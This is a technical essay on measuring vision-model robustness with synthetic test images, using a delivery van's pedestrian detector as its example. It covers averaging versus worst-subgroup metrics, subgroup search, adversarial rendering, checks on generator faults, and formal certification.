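Suppose 5% of the pedestrians the van encounters are within 10 metres, and it misses 2% of them. Another 40% are beyond 40 metres, and it misses 20% of those. Distant misses are then 80 times as common as close ones. If a close miss does 100 times as much harm as a distant one, close misses still contribute more to the total harm (0.10 against 0.08). A plain average can therefore make a detector look either safer or less safe than it is. It looks less safe when harmless distant misses lower the score. Engineers can also account for severity by rendering more of the dangerous cases, but then the test's plain average no longer estimates recall in traffic.

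If two averages match, the subgroups may still differ. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026), a paper on synthetic survey respondents, notes that a synthetic sample can match a population's mean and be wrong for every subgroup if the errors cancel. The same could happen with the van. If real recall is 0.96 by day and 0.80 at night, and synthetic recall is 0.90 by day and 0.86 at night, both average 0.88 when day and night are equally common.

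### Averaging over the worst part

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, lies between the average and the worst subgroup. To compute it, the makers sort all cases by the error rate of their subgroup, take the worst fraction α, and average over that. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, apply it to the testing of trained models. In the notation used here,

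CVaR = min over η of { η + (1/α) × Σ p(z) × max(r(z) − η, 0) }.

The minimum occurs when η is the error rate at which the worst fraction begins. For the van's detector, with a miss rate of 0.40 on 2% of cases and 0.01 on the rest, this gives:

| Worst fraction α | Average miss rate within it |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.018 |
| 10% | 0.088 |
| 5% | 0.166 |
| 2% | 0.400 |

Li and colleagues also find the smallest α at which the error is still acceptable. If the makers accept a miss rate of 10%, this α is 8.7%. Any part of the traffic that can be picked out using the listed dimensions and makes up at least 8.7% of cases then has a miss rate of at most 10%. The result also means that if the makers sell the van in another city with different traffic, the average miss rate stays within 10% as long as no combination becomes more than 11.5 (1/0.087) times as common and the miss rate within each combination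 stays the same.

The calculation has to use the error rates of subgroups, not single hits and misses. The worst 1% of single results are all misses for any detector that misses more than 1% of pedestrians, and this detector misses 1.8%.

Li and colleagues tried the measure on satellite images of 62 kinds of land use. They compared four classifiers on 11,483 images from the same years as the training images, then checked the outcome on 22,108 images from 2016 to 2018. One classifier was built on CLIP, and the other three started from networks trained on ImageNet.

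| Classifier | Average loss, earlier images | Accuracy, earlier images | Accuracy, later images | Accuracy, later images from Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-based | 2.78 | 61% | 56% | 38% |
| DenseNet, standard training | 2.78 | 61% | 53% | 33% |
| DenseNet, invariant training | 2.44 | 59% | 51% | 31% |
| DPN-68 | 2.75 | 61% | 53% | 31% |

The DenseNet with invariant training had the lowest average loss on the earlier images, but the CLIP-based classifier had the best worst-fraction estimates, by a margin that grew as α shrank. The CLIP-based classifier then performed best on the later images. This is encouraging, but it is only one comparison of four models. The loss also penalises confident mistakes heavily, so part of the CLIP-based model's lead may come from being less confident when it is wrong.

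Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, propose a different compromise, requiring a model to withstand most changes to a single image instead of all of them. The van's makers, for example, could render one pedestrian under many allowed conditions and require the detector to find her in 99% of the versions.

### Why the worst of many subgroups looks too bad

Suppose the detector's true miss rate is exactly 5% in all 720 combinations, and the makers test each with 50 images. They expect 2.5 misses per combination, but chance will give some more and some fewer. The probability of 8 or more misses in a given combination is about 0.0032, so the probability that at least one of the 720 gets that many is

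1 − (1 − 0.0032)^720 ≈ 0.90.

About nine times in ten, the worst subgroup will have a measured miss rate of 16% or more, over three times the true value. About 55 combinations will have no misses at all. Someone who read only these extremes would conclude that the detector is much worse on some combinations than others, when its true miss rate is the same for all of them.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed the effect in a simulation. They split 5,000 people into 5 to 150 equal groups and computed six measures of how much a model's performance differs between groups, including the gap between the best and the worst. All six were too high on average, and the overestimate grew with the number of groups. A model's performance can therefore seem to vary more across 40 languages than across 15 age bands just because there are more languages.

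Their remedy is to measure the variance between groups and subtract the part that chance explains:

corrected variance = observed variance − average sampling variance.

With 50 images per combination and a miss rate of 5%, the sampling variance is 0.05 × 0.95/50 = 0.00095. If the observed variance between the van's combinations is also 0.00095, there is no sign that the combinations really differ. If it is 0.0020, the remaining 0.00105 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. The makers can use this to tell whether the combinations differ, but not which one is worst or how high its miss rate is.

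A common way to get a confidence interval is the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the test results with replacement and recomputes the statistic each time. Lum and colleagues found that when all their groups performed equally, the usual 95% bootstrap intervals for the variance never contained the true value in 1,000 runs. Resampling adds random variation to what is already in the data, and the intervals became reliable only when the researchers subtracted both. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021), a study of medical prediction models, takes the worst subgroup in each bootstrap sample to get an interval for worst-subgroup performance. This method should do little harm with a few large subgroups, but with 720 small ones the added variation would exaggerate how badly the worst subgroup performs.

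### Getting an honest figure for the worst subgroup

The simplest remedy is to render new images for the subgroup that looked worst and ignore the old ones. If that subgroup's true miss rate is 5%, the model will miss about 20 of 400 new images, and the subgroup will no longer look unusually bad.

The makers should retest more than one subgroup, because the one that is really weak may not score worst in the first test. A combination with a true miss rate of 15% will show fewer than 8 misses in 50 images about half the time, but at least 5 misses 89% of the time. About 75 ordinary combinations will also show at least 5. Retesting every combination with 5 or more misses, at 400 images each, would take about 30,000 images, compared with 288,000 for all 720. The worst miss rate measured in the retest will still be too high, but by two or three percentage points instead of eleven.

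Correcting for many comparisons needs no new images, but it makes real weaknesses harder to detect. The Bonferroni method divides the accepted risk of a false alarm, here 5%, by the number of comparisons. A combination in the van's test would then need at least 11 misses in 50 before the makers could conclude that its true miss rate is above 5%. The combination with a true miss rate of 15% would have that many misses only 12% of the time.

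To promise that no combination is worse than a certain level, the makers can compute the ordinary 95% upper bound for each combination and report the largest. They don't need to correct for the number of combinations, because the promise is false only if the worst combination's true miss rate exceeds its own bound, which happens at most 5% of the time. But a combination with 8 misses in 50 images has an upper bound of about 27%, so the promise would be weak. With 400 images for every combination, the largest bound would typically be about 11%. These figures assume that the images are independent, which 400 pictures of one person in one street would not be.

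Testers who can't get more data can correct the estimate instead. *Distilling heterogeneous treatment effects* (2025), on finding the groups that respond most strongly to a treatment, adjusts for the fact that the group was chosen because its result was the largest. If the true value equalled the corrected estimate, the group would show a result at least as large as the observed one in half the cases where it was chosen.

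Many testers also set a minimum subgroup size. *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (2025) explains that some limit is hard to avoid because, with many attributes, some subgroups have too few samples to measure. The van's five dimensions define 2,399 subgroups, including broad ones such as "night" or "dark clothing in rain". In a collection of photographs, many of these would contain few people or none. Lum and colleagues warn that dropping small groups from the analysis can exclude people who are already marginalized. With a generator, testers don't have to drop these groups, because they can render as many wheelchair users as they need.

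### More images do not repair the generator

Fresh synthetic images remove the error due to chance but not the error due to the generator. The miss rate that the makers measure in a subgroup is roughly

measured rate = true rate + generator's bias + chance.

Adding images reduces the chance part but not the bias. A renderer that can't reproduce reflective vests, for example, will draw them too dull in every new batch.

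Picking the worst subgroup also tends to pick out the generator's faults. A subgroup can rank worst because the model's true error rate on it is high, because faults in the generated images inflate the measured rate, or because of chance. Testing a second batch rules out only chance. To separate the other two explanations, the test's makers have to inspect the images, compare them with photographs of staged scenes, or try a generator unlikely to have the same fault.

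Synthetic images can nevertheless estimate a classifier's performance more accurately than a small real test set. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) compares both with a large real test set for disease classifiers. For female patients under 20, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was off by 0.114 on the small real set and by 0.002 on the synthetic set. The synthetic set also ranked seven subgroups by recall in the same order as the large real set. However, the remaining bias varied between subgroups, and the large real set was needed to find where it was greatest.

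### Searching a dataset for weak subgroups

The 2025 study by Gannamaneni and colleagues shows what such a search finds in photographs. Their method has four steps:

1. Experts list the dimensions, such as age, clothing colour and occlusion.
2. CLIP labels every person in the dataset along these dimensions, unless the dataset already has the labels.
3. A program called SliceLine goes through all subgroups defined by one or two dimensions, discards those below a minimum size (1% of the data), and ranks the rest.
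4. The researchers correct the error rates for CLIP's mistakes, using hand checks of 60 images per label.

SliceLine does not simply rank by error rate. Its score for a subgroup is

0.95 × (e − ē)/ē − 0.05 × (1 − q)/q,

where e is the subgroup's error, ē is the average error and q is the subgroup's share of the data. A subgroup with 10% of the data and twice the average error scores 0.50. One with 2% of the data and four times the average error scores only 0.40. The top result is therefore a compromise between weakness and size, and a small subgroup that fails almost always can rank below a larger one that fails moderately often.

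The correction in the fourth step works like this. Suppose 80% of the people CLIP labels "dark clothing" really wear it, 90% of its "other clothing" labels are right, and the detector misses 17% of the former and 6.5% of the latter. The corrected miss rate for dark clothing is

(0.17 × 0.9 − 0.065 × 0.2) ÷ (0.8 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.20.

This assumes that CLIP's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's, and the researchers found that this is not always so.

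The first test used CelebA, a collection of 202,599 celebrity photographs with reliable labels. The classifier correctly recognized that the picture showed a person 94.4% of the time. But for women wearing hats, it was wrong 69% of the time, often answering "artifact". These women made up 1.5% of the images and about 18% of the errors. The subgroup's error rate estimated from CLIP's labels alone was 38%. The correction raised the estimate to 61%, much closer to the true 69%.

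The researchers then tested three models on pedestrians in street and railway photographs, leaving out people who appeared very small:

| Dataset | Average error | Worst of the top five subgroups | Corrected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100k (streets) | 5.7% | partly hidden, not blurry | 22.1% |
| Cityscapes (streets) | 1.5% | dark-skinned adults | 10.5% |
| RailSem19 (railways) | 64.4% | young and dark-skinned | 100% |

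These figures are less reliable than those for CelebA because the true labels were not available. On BDD100k, all five top subgroups contain the label "not blurry", which would mean that the detector does worse on sharp images. But CLIP's "not blurry" labels were right only 48% of the time and its "blurry" labels 71%, so the correction formula divides by 0.48 + 0.71 − 1 = 0.19. Dividing by 0.19 magnifies small errors about fivefold, and with 60 checks per label, the 0.19 is itself uncertain by about 0.09. On RailSem19, the published difference from the average implies a corrected error of 110%, so the correction must have overshot. The Cityscapes result rests on better labels and is more worrying, since all five top subgroups involve dark skin. The average there may overstate performance, because most of the images are also in the dataset's training portion.

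The van's makers could run the same search without CLIP, using the renderer's scene files as labels.

### The case for each kind of figure

A strong argument for averages is that, with the right weights, they estimate how much harm a system will do. Suppose the developers can make only one improvement. They could raise recall from 0.95 to 0.97 at dusk, which accounts for 20% of encounters, or from 0.50 to 0.90 in a combination of conditions that accounts for 0.1%. The first would prevent 4 misses per 1,000 encounters and the second 0.4. If the developers considered only the worst subgroup, they would choose the second.

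An average can be the same whether everyone faces a small risk or a few people face a large one. Even with an average recall of 0.99, the detector might miss the same wheelchair user every day. As Abrecht and colleagues warn, an average can also hide hard cases among many easy ones, such as large, unobstructed objects.

Failures within a weak subgroup also persist. The Lamarr Institute's post notes that real scenes have continuity, so a model that is weak on some feature in one scene will probably be weak on it in later ones. A detector that misses a random 5% of pedestrians in each frame will miss the same person three frames running about once in 8,000 cases. If it misses the same 5% every time, it will miss one pedestrian in 20 in all three frames.

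Judging a model by its worst subgroup protects such people. Li and colleagues compare their measure to the philosopher John Rawls's principle that arrangements should favour the worst-off. Used alone, though, worst-subgroup performance can lead to odd choices. A detector with a recall of 0.80 everywhere would beat one with 0.79 in one rare combination and 0.99 in all the others. The worst-subgroup score also gets worse when somebody adds a dimension to the description, even if the detector stays the same.

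This problem is most severe for the worst single image. If a detector fails on one valid image in a million, a domain of a billion images contains about a thousand failures, and there are far more than a billion possible street scenes. Practically every detector's worst image will be a miss, so testers can't use it to tell a good detector from a bad one. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes excessive caution as a common trait of worst-case methods in other fields too, including control engineering. Testers also usually can't compute the true maximum, because a search gives them only the worst image found so far. That image is still useful, because one valid failure disproves a claim that the detector never fails and gives engineers a scene to study.

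For the van, it is sensible to use both the average and the worst subgroup. The makers could set a minimum recall for every combination, stricter at short range, and then choose the detector with the best traffic-weighted average among those that meet it. With a minimum of 0.85 in the earlier comparison, they would choose the rival with 0.90 and 0.97, even though its average recall is 1.3 points lower. If no detector reaches the minimum in some combination, the van needs another safeguard there.

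### What to report

Each figure answers a different question:

| Question | Figure |
|---|---|
| How many pedestrians will the detector miss in a year? | average, with traffic shares as weights |
| How much harm will the misses do? | average, weighted by traffic share and severity |
| How bad could the average get if the traffic changes? | CVaR |
| Is there a kind of pedestrian it tends to miss? | worst subgroup |
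| Can it fail at all under the stated conditions? | worst single image |

A complete test report gives enough detail for somebody else to recompute these figures with other weights. For the van, it might contain entries like these:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| What was tested | detector version, renderer version and version of the 720-combination description |
| Sampling | 50 images per combination, each with a different person and street |
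| Average | recall 0.982, with weights from recorded encounters; source of the weights stated |
| Worst fraction | miss rate of 0.166 in the worst 5% of traffic |
| Worst subgroup | dark clothing, night, fog, 40–80 m, heavy occlusion: recall 0.41 on 400 fresh images (95% interval 0.36 to 0.46) |
| Selection | worst of 720 combinations; all those with 5 or more misses retested |
| Single failures | number of failing images found, how the makers searched and how many images they tried |
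| Image checks | share of valid images in the worst subgroup, and results on matching photographs |
| Full results | images and misses for every combination |

The image checks should cover the worst subgroup separately, because a renderer whose images are 99% valid overall could still produce mostly faulty images for that subgroup.

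## Searching for the worst cases, and what it means to find none

The fifth premise in the argument for robustness is that the sampling or search was able to find the bad cases. Suppose the van's detector misses pedestrians who stand directly in front of a low sun, and such scenes make up one in 100,000 of the images the renderer can produce. If the makers render 10,000 images at random, the chance that at least one shows the failure is

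1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.095.

If a model fails on about one in every 100,000 images, testers who sample at random would need about 300,000 images for a 95% chance of finding a failure. A search makes better use of the same number of images, either by using earlier results to choose the next image or by testing rare combinations of attributes as often as common ones.

Random images from a text-to-image model can miss whole subgroups. Metzen and colleagues divided pictures of cars into 100 subgroups by colour, background and type of car. They generated 40,000 images with the prompt "An image of a car" and used CLIP to sort them. At least one subgroup made up less than 0.01% of the images. When they named the subgroups in the prompts, every subgroup made up at least 0.5% of the images. An even split would give each one 1%.

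### Following the gradient through a renderer

Attackers use gradients to see how the model's loss would change with each pixel. With a differentiable renderer, software can also compute how each pixel would change if a scene setting, such as the sun's height, changed slightly. The chain rule combines the two:

∂L/∂θ_j = Σ (∂L/∂x_i) × (∂x_i/∂θ_j)

Here L is the loss, θ_j is one scene setting, and the sum runs over all pixels x_i. The van's makers could start with a scene the detector handles correctly and compute this value for the sun's height and the pedestrian's position. They would move each setting a little in the direction that raises the loss, render the scene again, and repeat until the detector fails or they reach a step limit.

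In *Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering*, Jain, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) adapted three pixel attacks in this way. They tested a VGG-16 classifier on rendered objects from 12 classes, mostly by rotating the objects. For comparison, they drew rotations at random and with Halton sampling, which spreads samples more evenly than random sampling does.

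| How the researchers chose the images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original renderings | 98.6% |
| Gradient search, strongest of three | 48.5% |
| Gradient search, weakest of three | 65.7% |
| Random rotations up to 17° | 83.0% |
| Random rotations up to 43° | 58.2% |
| Halton sampling up to 17° | 75.7% |
| Halton sampling up to 43° | 27.4% |

Halton sampling over the wide range gave the lowest accuracy, but it needed about five times as many trials to find an effective failure. The permitted range matters as much as the method, so a figure from a search means little unless the range is also given. Ranges are also hard to compare across settings. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that there is no obvious way to say whether a 10° turn is a bigger change than a different colour.

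Retraining on the failures from the strongest search raised accuracy on those images from 48.5% to 95%. When the researchers repeated the search against a retrained classifier, its accuracy on the new images was 87.9%. Accuracy on the old failures therefore overstates how much retraining has helped.

Gradients can guide the search only through settings that vary continuously. They can't guide a switch from "fog" to "snow", and they give no direction where the loss is flat.

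### Redrawing one object in a photograph

In 2020, Shetty, Fritz and Schiele, in *Towards Automated Testing and Robustification by Semantic Adversarial Data Generation*, applied the same idea to photographs. They trained a network that draws an object from a map of its parts and a list of numbers describing each part's appearance. The search has five steps:

1. Erase one object from a photograph and fill the gap with background.
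2. Pick several real objects of the same class as templates.
3. Redraw the erased object in its original shape, giving each part a weighted mix of the templates' appearances.
4. Paste it back and run the detector.
5. Use the gradient to adjust the weights so that the detector's loss rises, and repeat for ten steps.

They tested YOLOv3, a widely used detector, on 37,000 photographs from the COCO collection. Its mean average precision, which combines precision and recall over all classes, fell from 81.2 to 62.4 when the search changed one object's appearance. It fell to 59.5 when the search could also move and resize the object, and to 46.5 with two such objects. (The starting score was high because the photographs came from the training set.)

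Some objects blended into the background, and others partly covered a neighbouring object. Small colour changes also caused failures, as when the detector labelled a cow as a horse. In other cases the surroundings misled it, and it mistook a white dog near some sheep for a sheep. These descriptions are more useful to a developer than the drop in the score, because they suggest what to add to the training data.

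### Ranking subgroups with text prompts

Metzen and colleagues, who work at Bosch, search over descriptions instead of single images. They estimate the classifier's expected loss on each subgroup from a few generated images:

1. Experts write the input domain model as a product of semantic dimensions.
2. Combinatorial testing selects subgroups that cover every triple of values.
3. A template turns each subgroup into a prompt, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 generates 16 images from it.
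4. The classifier processes the images, and software ranks the subgroups by the median of its confidence in the correct class or in a particular wrong one.

They use the median because a few badly drawn images can't change it much, but the median can also hide a failure that affects only a minority of images.

In the main experiment, five ImageNet classifiers had to recognise minivans. Combinations of viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background gave 18,720 subgroups. The researchers tested 1,230 of these, which took 19,680 images; testing all of them would have taken about 300,000. They found subgroups in which the classifiers tended to mistake minivans for pickups, police vans or snowploughs.

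The prompt that caused the most confusion with snowploughs described a small orange minivan from behind in front of a snowy forest. A VGG16 labelled 25% of the images generated from this prompt as snowploughs. The researchers suggest that snowploughs are more often orange and more often in snowy forests than minivans are, and that a rear view doesn't show whether the vehicle has a plough. An analysis of variance showed that at least three dimensions were needed to explain most of the variation in this error.

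A second experiment used pictures of people. In some subgroups, including elderly African men with long hair, up to 25% of the images received the label "ape". This error is unacceptable no matter how rare the subgroup is in the test data.

Metzen and colleagues planted 20 errors in a classifier based on CLIP to test whether the method could find them. Each error made the classifier likely to mistake one subgroup of cars, defined by colour, type and background, for trucks. With 16 images per subgroup, the ranking was close to the best they achieved. Stable Diffusion 1.5 worked much better than the newer versions 2.0 and 2.1, apparently because its images followed the prompts more closely.

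This method tests a fixed list of subgroups. SeFaR (2026) instead uses each round's failures to choose the features for the next round.

### Growing the region where the model is right

Hamdi and Ghanem (2019), in *Towards Analyzing Semantic Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, looked for whole ranges of conditions in which a classifier works. They rendered objects from different horizontal angles and heights and recorded the classifier's confidence in the correct class. Their method grows a region in four steps:

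1. Choose a starting viewpoint.
2. Put a small box around it, with a lowest and highest value for each angle.
3. Measure the confidence at the corners of the box and, in one version of the method, at the corners of a slightly larger box.
4. Move the sides outwards where confidence stays high and inwards where it drops, and repeat.

The same procedure could find the range of sun positions in which the van's detector recognises a pedestrian. It needs far fewer images than a grid search. A grid with 180 values for each of eight settings has about 10^18 points. A box in eight dimensions has 256 corners, so 800 steps with two boxes take about 410,000 images, at one image per corner.

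The researchers applied it to 100 objects from ten classes. The table shows the average size of the regions as a share of all viewpoints:

| Classifier | Size of region | Error on ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 8.9% | 43.5% |
| VGG-11 | 9.7% | 31.0% |
| ResNet50 | 16.8% | 23.9% |
| InceptionV3 | 7.9% | 22.6% |

InceptionV3 was the most accurate on photographs but had the smallest regions. But the researchers selected objects using a ResNet's average confidence, which may have favoured ResNet50.

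A grown region can also contain viewpoints where the classifier fails. Hamdi and Ghanem mapped some objects in full and found "traps", small areas of failure surrounded by viewpoints that the classifier handled with high confidence. In one example, a slight turn of a teapot reduced InceptionV3's confidence from 100% to almost 0%. Because the method measures confidence only at a box's corners, it can grow the box around a trap without detecting it.

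### Why a search also finds the generator's errors

As with ImageNet-D, keeping only the images a model fails on raises the share of faulty ones. A search that follows the loss can also create faulty images, because a badly drawn pedestrian raises the loss just as an image that exposes a real weakness does. When Shetty and colleagues let the search change an object's appearance freely, it often drifted towards unrealistic images, which also fooled the detector. Training on such images lowered the detector's score on ordinary photographs from 46.2 to 45.8, while training on images from the restricted search raised it to 46.5.

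Newer generators still make such errors. Hayes and Goldblum (2025), in *FineGRAIN*, tested five text-to-image models from the Flux and Stable Diffusion 3 families for 27 kinds of failure, such as drawing the wrong number of objects or giving them the wrong colours. *FailureAtlas* (2025) actively searches for failures in text-to-image models and reports preliminary evidence linking them to scarce training data. If that link holds, generators will tend to fail on the same rare subgroups as the models under test, so the worst result of a search needs the most checking.

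### Checking what the search found

One precaution is to limit the search to plausible settings. Shetty and colleagues required the weights in their mixes to be positive and add up to 1, which keeps every part between the appearances of real objects. The van's makers could take the limits for each setting from recorded trips. Either way, the search can't find failures outside the limits. For example, mixing templates can't produce a reflective vest if none of them includes one.

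Limits do not make every image valid, so people still need to check the images. Three people judged each of 250 redrawn objects, and the majority accepted the label for 93% of them, compared with 99% for real objects. They also found the redrawn objects less typical of their class. In the study by Jain and colleagues, 30 participants named the object correctly in 98% of the images from the search. Faulty images are therefore unlikely to explain most of the failures, but any particular image could still be faulty, so the van's makers should review every failure they intend to act on.

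Running a second model on the same images takes little extra effort. VGG16 misclassified 25% of the orange minivans as snowploughs, but a newer classifier, ConvNeXt-B, did so for only 1%. Most of the images must therefore have contained enough evidence of a minivan for a classifier to recognise it. If both models had failed often, it would be harder to tell whether the images were faulty or the models shared a weakness.

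The makers can also rebuild the scene with a second generator. If the detector misses pedestrians in front of a low sun in images from both a 3D renderer and a diffusion model, a fault in one of the generators is unlikely to be the cause. Two diffusion models trained on similar photographs provide weaker evidence because they may share faults. If the failure disappears with the second generator, that generator may have left out the low sun, so the makers should check its images before they dismiss the failure.

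The strongest check is to find or stage the condition in the real world. Metzen and colleagues used CLIP to search a large collection of web images for orange minivans in snowy forests and selected 16 by hand. The classifiers mistook 6 to 8 of them for snowploughs, so the error also occurs in real photographs.

However, ConvNeXt-B failed on 6 of the 16 real photographs and only 1% of the synthetic images, a difference far larger than chance would explain. The search with CLIP may have favoured photographs that look like snowploughs, or the synthetic images may have been too easy for ConvNeXt-B. The photographs therefore support the claim that the weakness exists, but not the estimated failure rate.

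Confirming a weakness takes few photographs. Suppose the van's detector normally misses 2% of pedestrians at a given distance, and the makers stage 20 varied scenes with a low sun behind the pedestrian. If the sun made no difference, the detector would miss three or more of the 20 pedestrians less than 1% of the time.

### When random sampling finds no failure

Suppose the makers draw n images independently and the detector makes no mistake. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives the upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence:

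p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With 300 images the bound is 1%, and with 3,000 it is 0.1%. A single failure among the 300 images would raise the 1% bound to about 1.6%.

The bound holds only for the distribution the makers sampled from. If they sampled all 720 combinations equally, any seven would make up 0.97% of the images. The detector could fail on every image in those seven and still have a failure rate below 1%. If one of those combinations is common in a particular city, the detector's failure rate there could be much higher.

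The bound also holds only for the generator that made the images. If the renderer never produces glare, the result provides no evidence about how the model handles glare.

### When an adaptive search finds no failure

Suppose the makers run a gradient search from 300 random scenes, with nine further images each, and find no failure in the 3,000 images. They can't claim a bound of 0.1% on the failure rate. The search chose 2,700 of the images based on earlier ones, so those images are not independent draws from the distribution of interest.

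The 300 starting scenes still give a bound of 1%. The remaining images show only that this search rarely succeeds, which is true of a poor search against any detector. For example, a gradient search can pass close to one of Hamdi and Ghanem's traps and miss it if the loss around the trap is flat.

The makers can measure how good their search is by planting faults, as Metzen and colleagues did. They could train several copies of the detector to ignore people in particular conditions, such as those carrying umbrellas in fog, and run the search on each copy. If the search finds 19 of 20 planted faults, then finding none in the real detector is encouraging, but it means little if the search finds only five. Real faults may be harder to find than planted ones, so even a high success rate does not bound the detector's failure rate.

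A search over subgroups supports a separate claim about each subgroup it tests. Sixteen independent images without a failure put an upper bound of about 17% on that subgroup's failure rate. If the search in the minivan experiment had found no failures, 17,490 subgroups would still have had no images, even though every combination of three values appeared in at least one tested subgroup.

### Proving that no failure exists

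Formal certification replaces sampling with a proof. Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, present GCert, which uses the latent space of a generator. A point z in this space is a list of numbers that the generator G turns into an image. Moving the point in a suitable direction v changes one feature, such as the amount of fog. The aim is to prove that

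N(G(z + t·v)) = N(G(z)) for every t from 0 to T,

where N is the model under test and T is the largest change allowed. There are infinitely many values of t, so nobody could test them all.

The proof is possible because many networks use only piecewise linear operations. Such a network turns a straight line into a chain of straight segments, and software can compute where each segment begins and ends. The scores for all classes change linearly along each segment, so if the correct class has the highest score at both ends, it has the highest score everywhere between them.

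For small classifiers of handwritten digits, this exact method took less than four seconds per image. The average rotation that the classifiers could withstand ranged from 41° to 90°. For larger driving images, Yuan and colleagues used a faster method that checks a somewhat larger set of outputs than the network can produce. They tried to prove that a model's steering decision stays the same as rain or fog increases, using 500 images:

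| Largest change | Proofs for rain | Proofs for fog |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 97.5% | 96.2% |
| Medium | 80.3% | 75.2% |
| Heavy | 70.9% | 61.7% |

In the other cases, the steering decision may have changed, or the approximation may have been too coarse to prove that it stayed the same. Unlike a failed test, a failed proof of this kind does not provide an image on which the model fails.

Each successful proof covers one starting image and one direction, so separate proofs for fog and for rain do not cover fog and rain together. Testers still need sampling to extend the result to other scenes. If they drew 300 starting images at random and proved all of them safe, they could be 95% confident that the proof would fail for less than about 1% of such images.

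The proof also assumes that the generator has two properties: independence, meaning that the direction for fog changes only the fog, and continuity, meaning that the line contains all the intermediate amounts of fog and nothing else. Yuan and colleagues retrained their generators to have both properties and gave mathematical arguments that they do. For changes such as rotation and scaling, they also ran 10,000 checks on intermediate images, and all passed. They didn't make the same measurements for weather because the correct foggy version of a photograph is unknown.

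Certification needs no learned generator when the change has an exact formula. Weber (2023), in *Probabilistic Robustness Guarantees for Machine Learning Systems*, describes TSS, which certifies models against changes such as rotation, scaling and brightness. It smooths the model by combining its outputs over many random versions of the change. The guarantee holds with high probability and applies to the smoothed model. Changes like fog and clothing have no such simple formula, so GCert relies on a generator for them.

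That reliance also limits what GCert can prove about the world. Yuan and colleagues state that it can't certify changes that are missing from the generator's training data. A generator trained only on faces with closed eyes, for example, can't support a proof about open ones. Even when the training data includes a change, the proof covers only the images the generator produces. If real fog hides distant pedestrians more than the generated fog does, the van's detector could miss them on the road without contradicting the proof.
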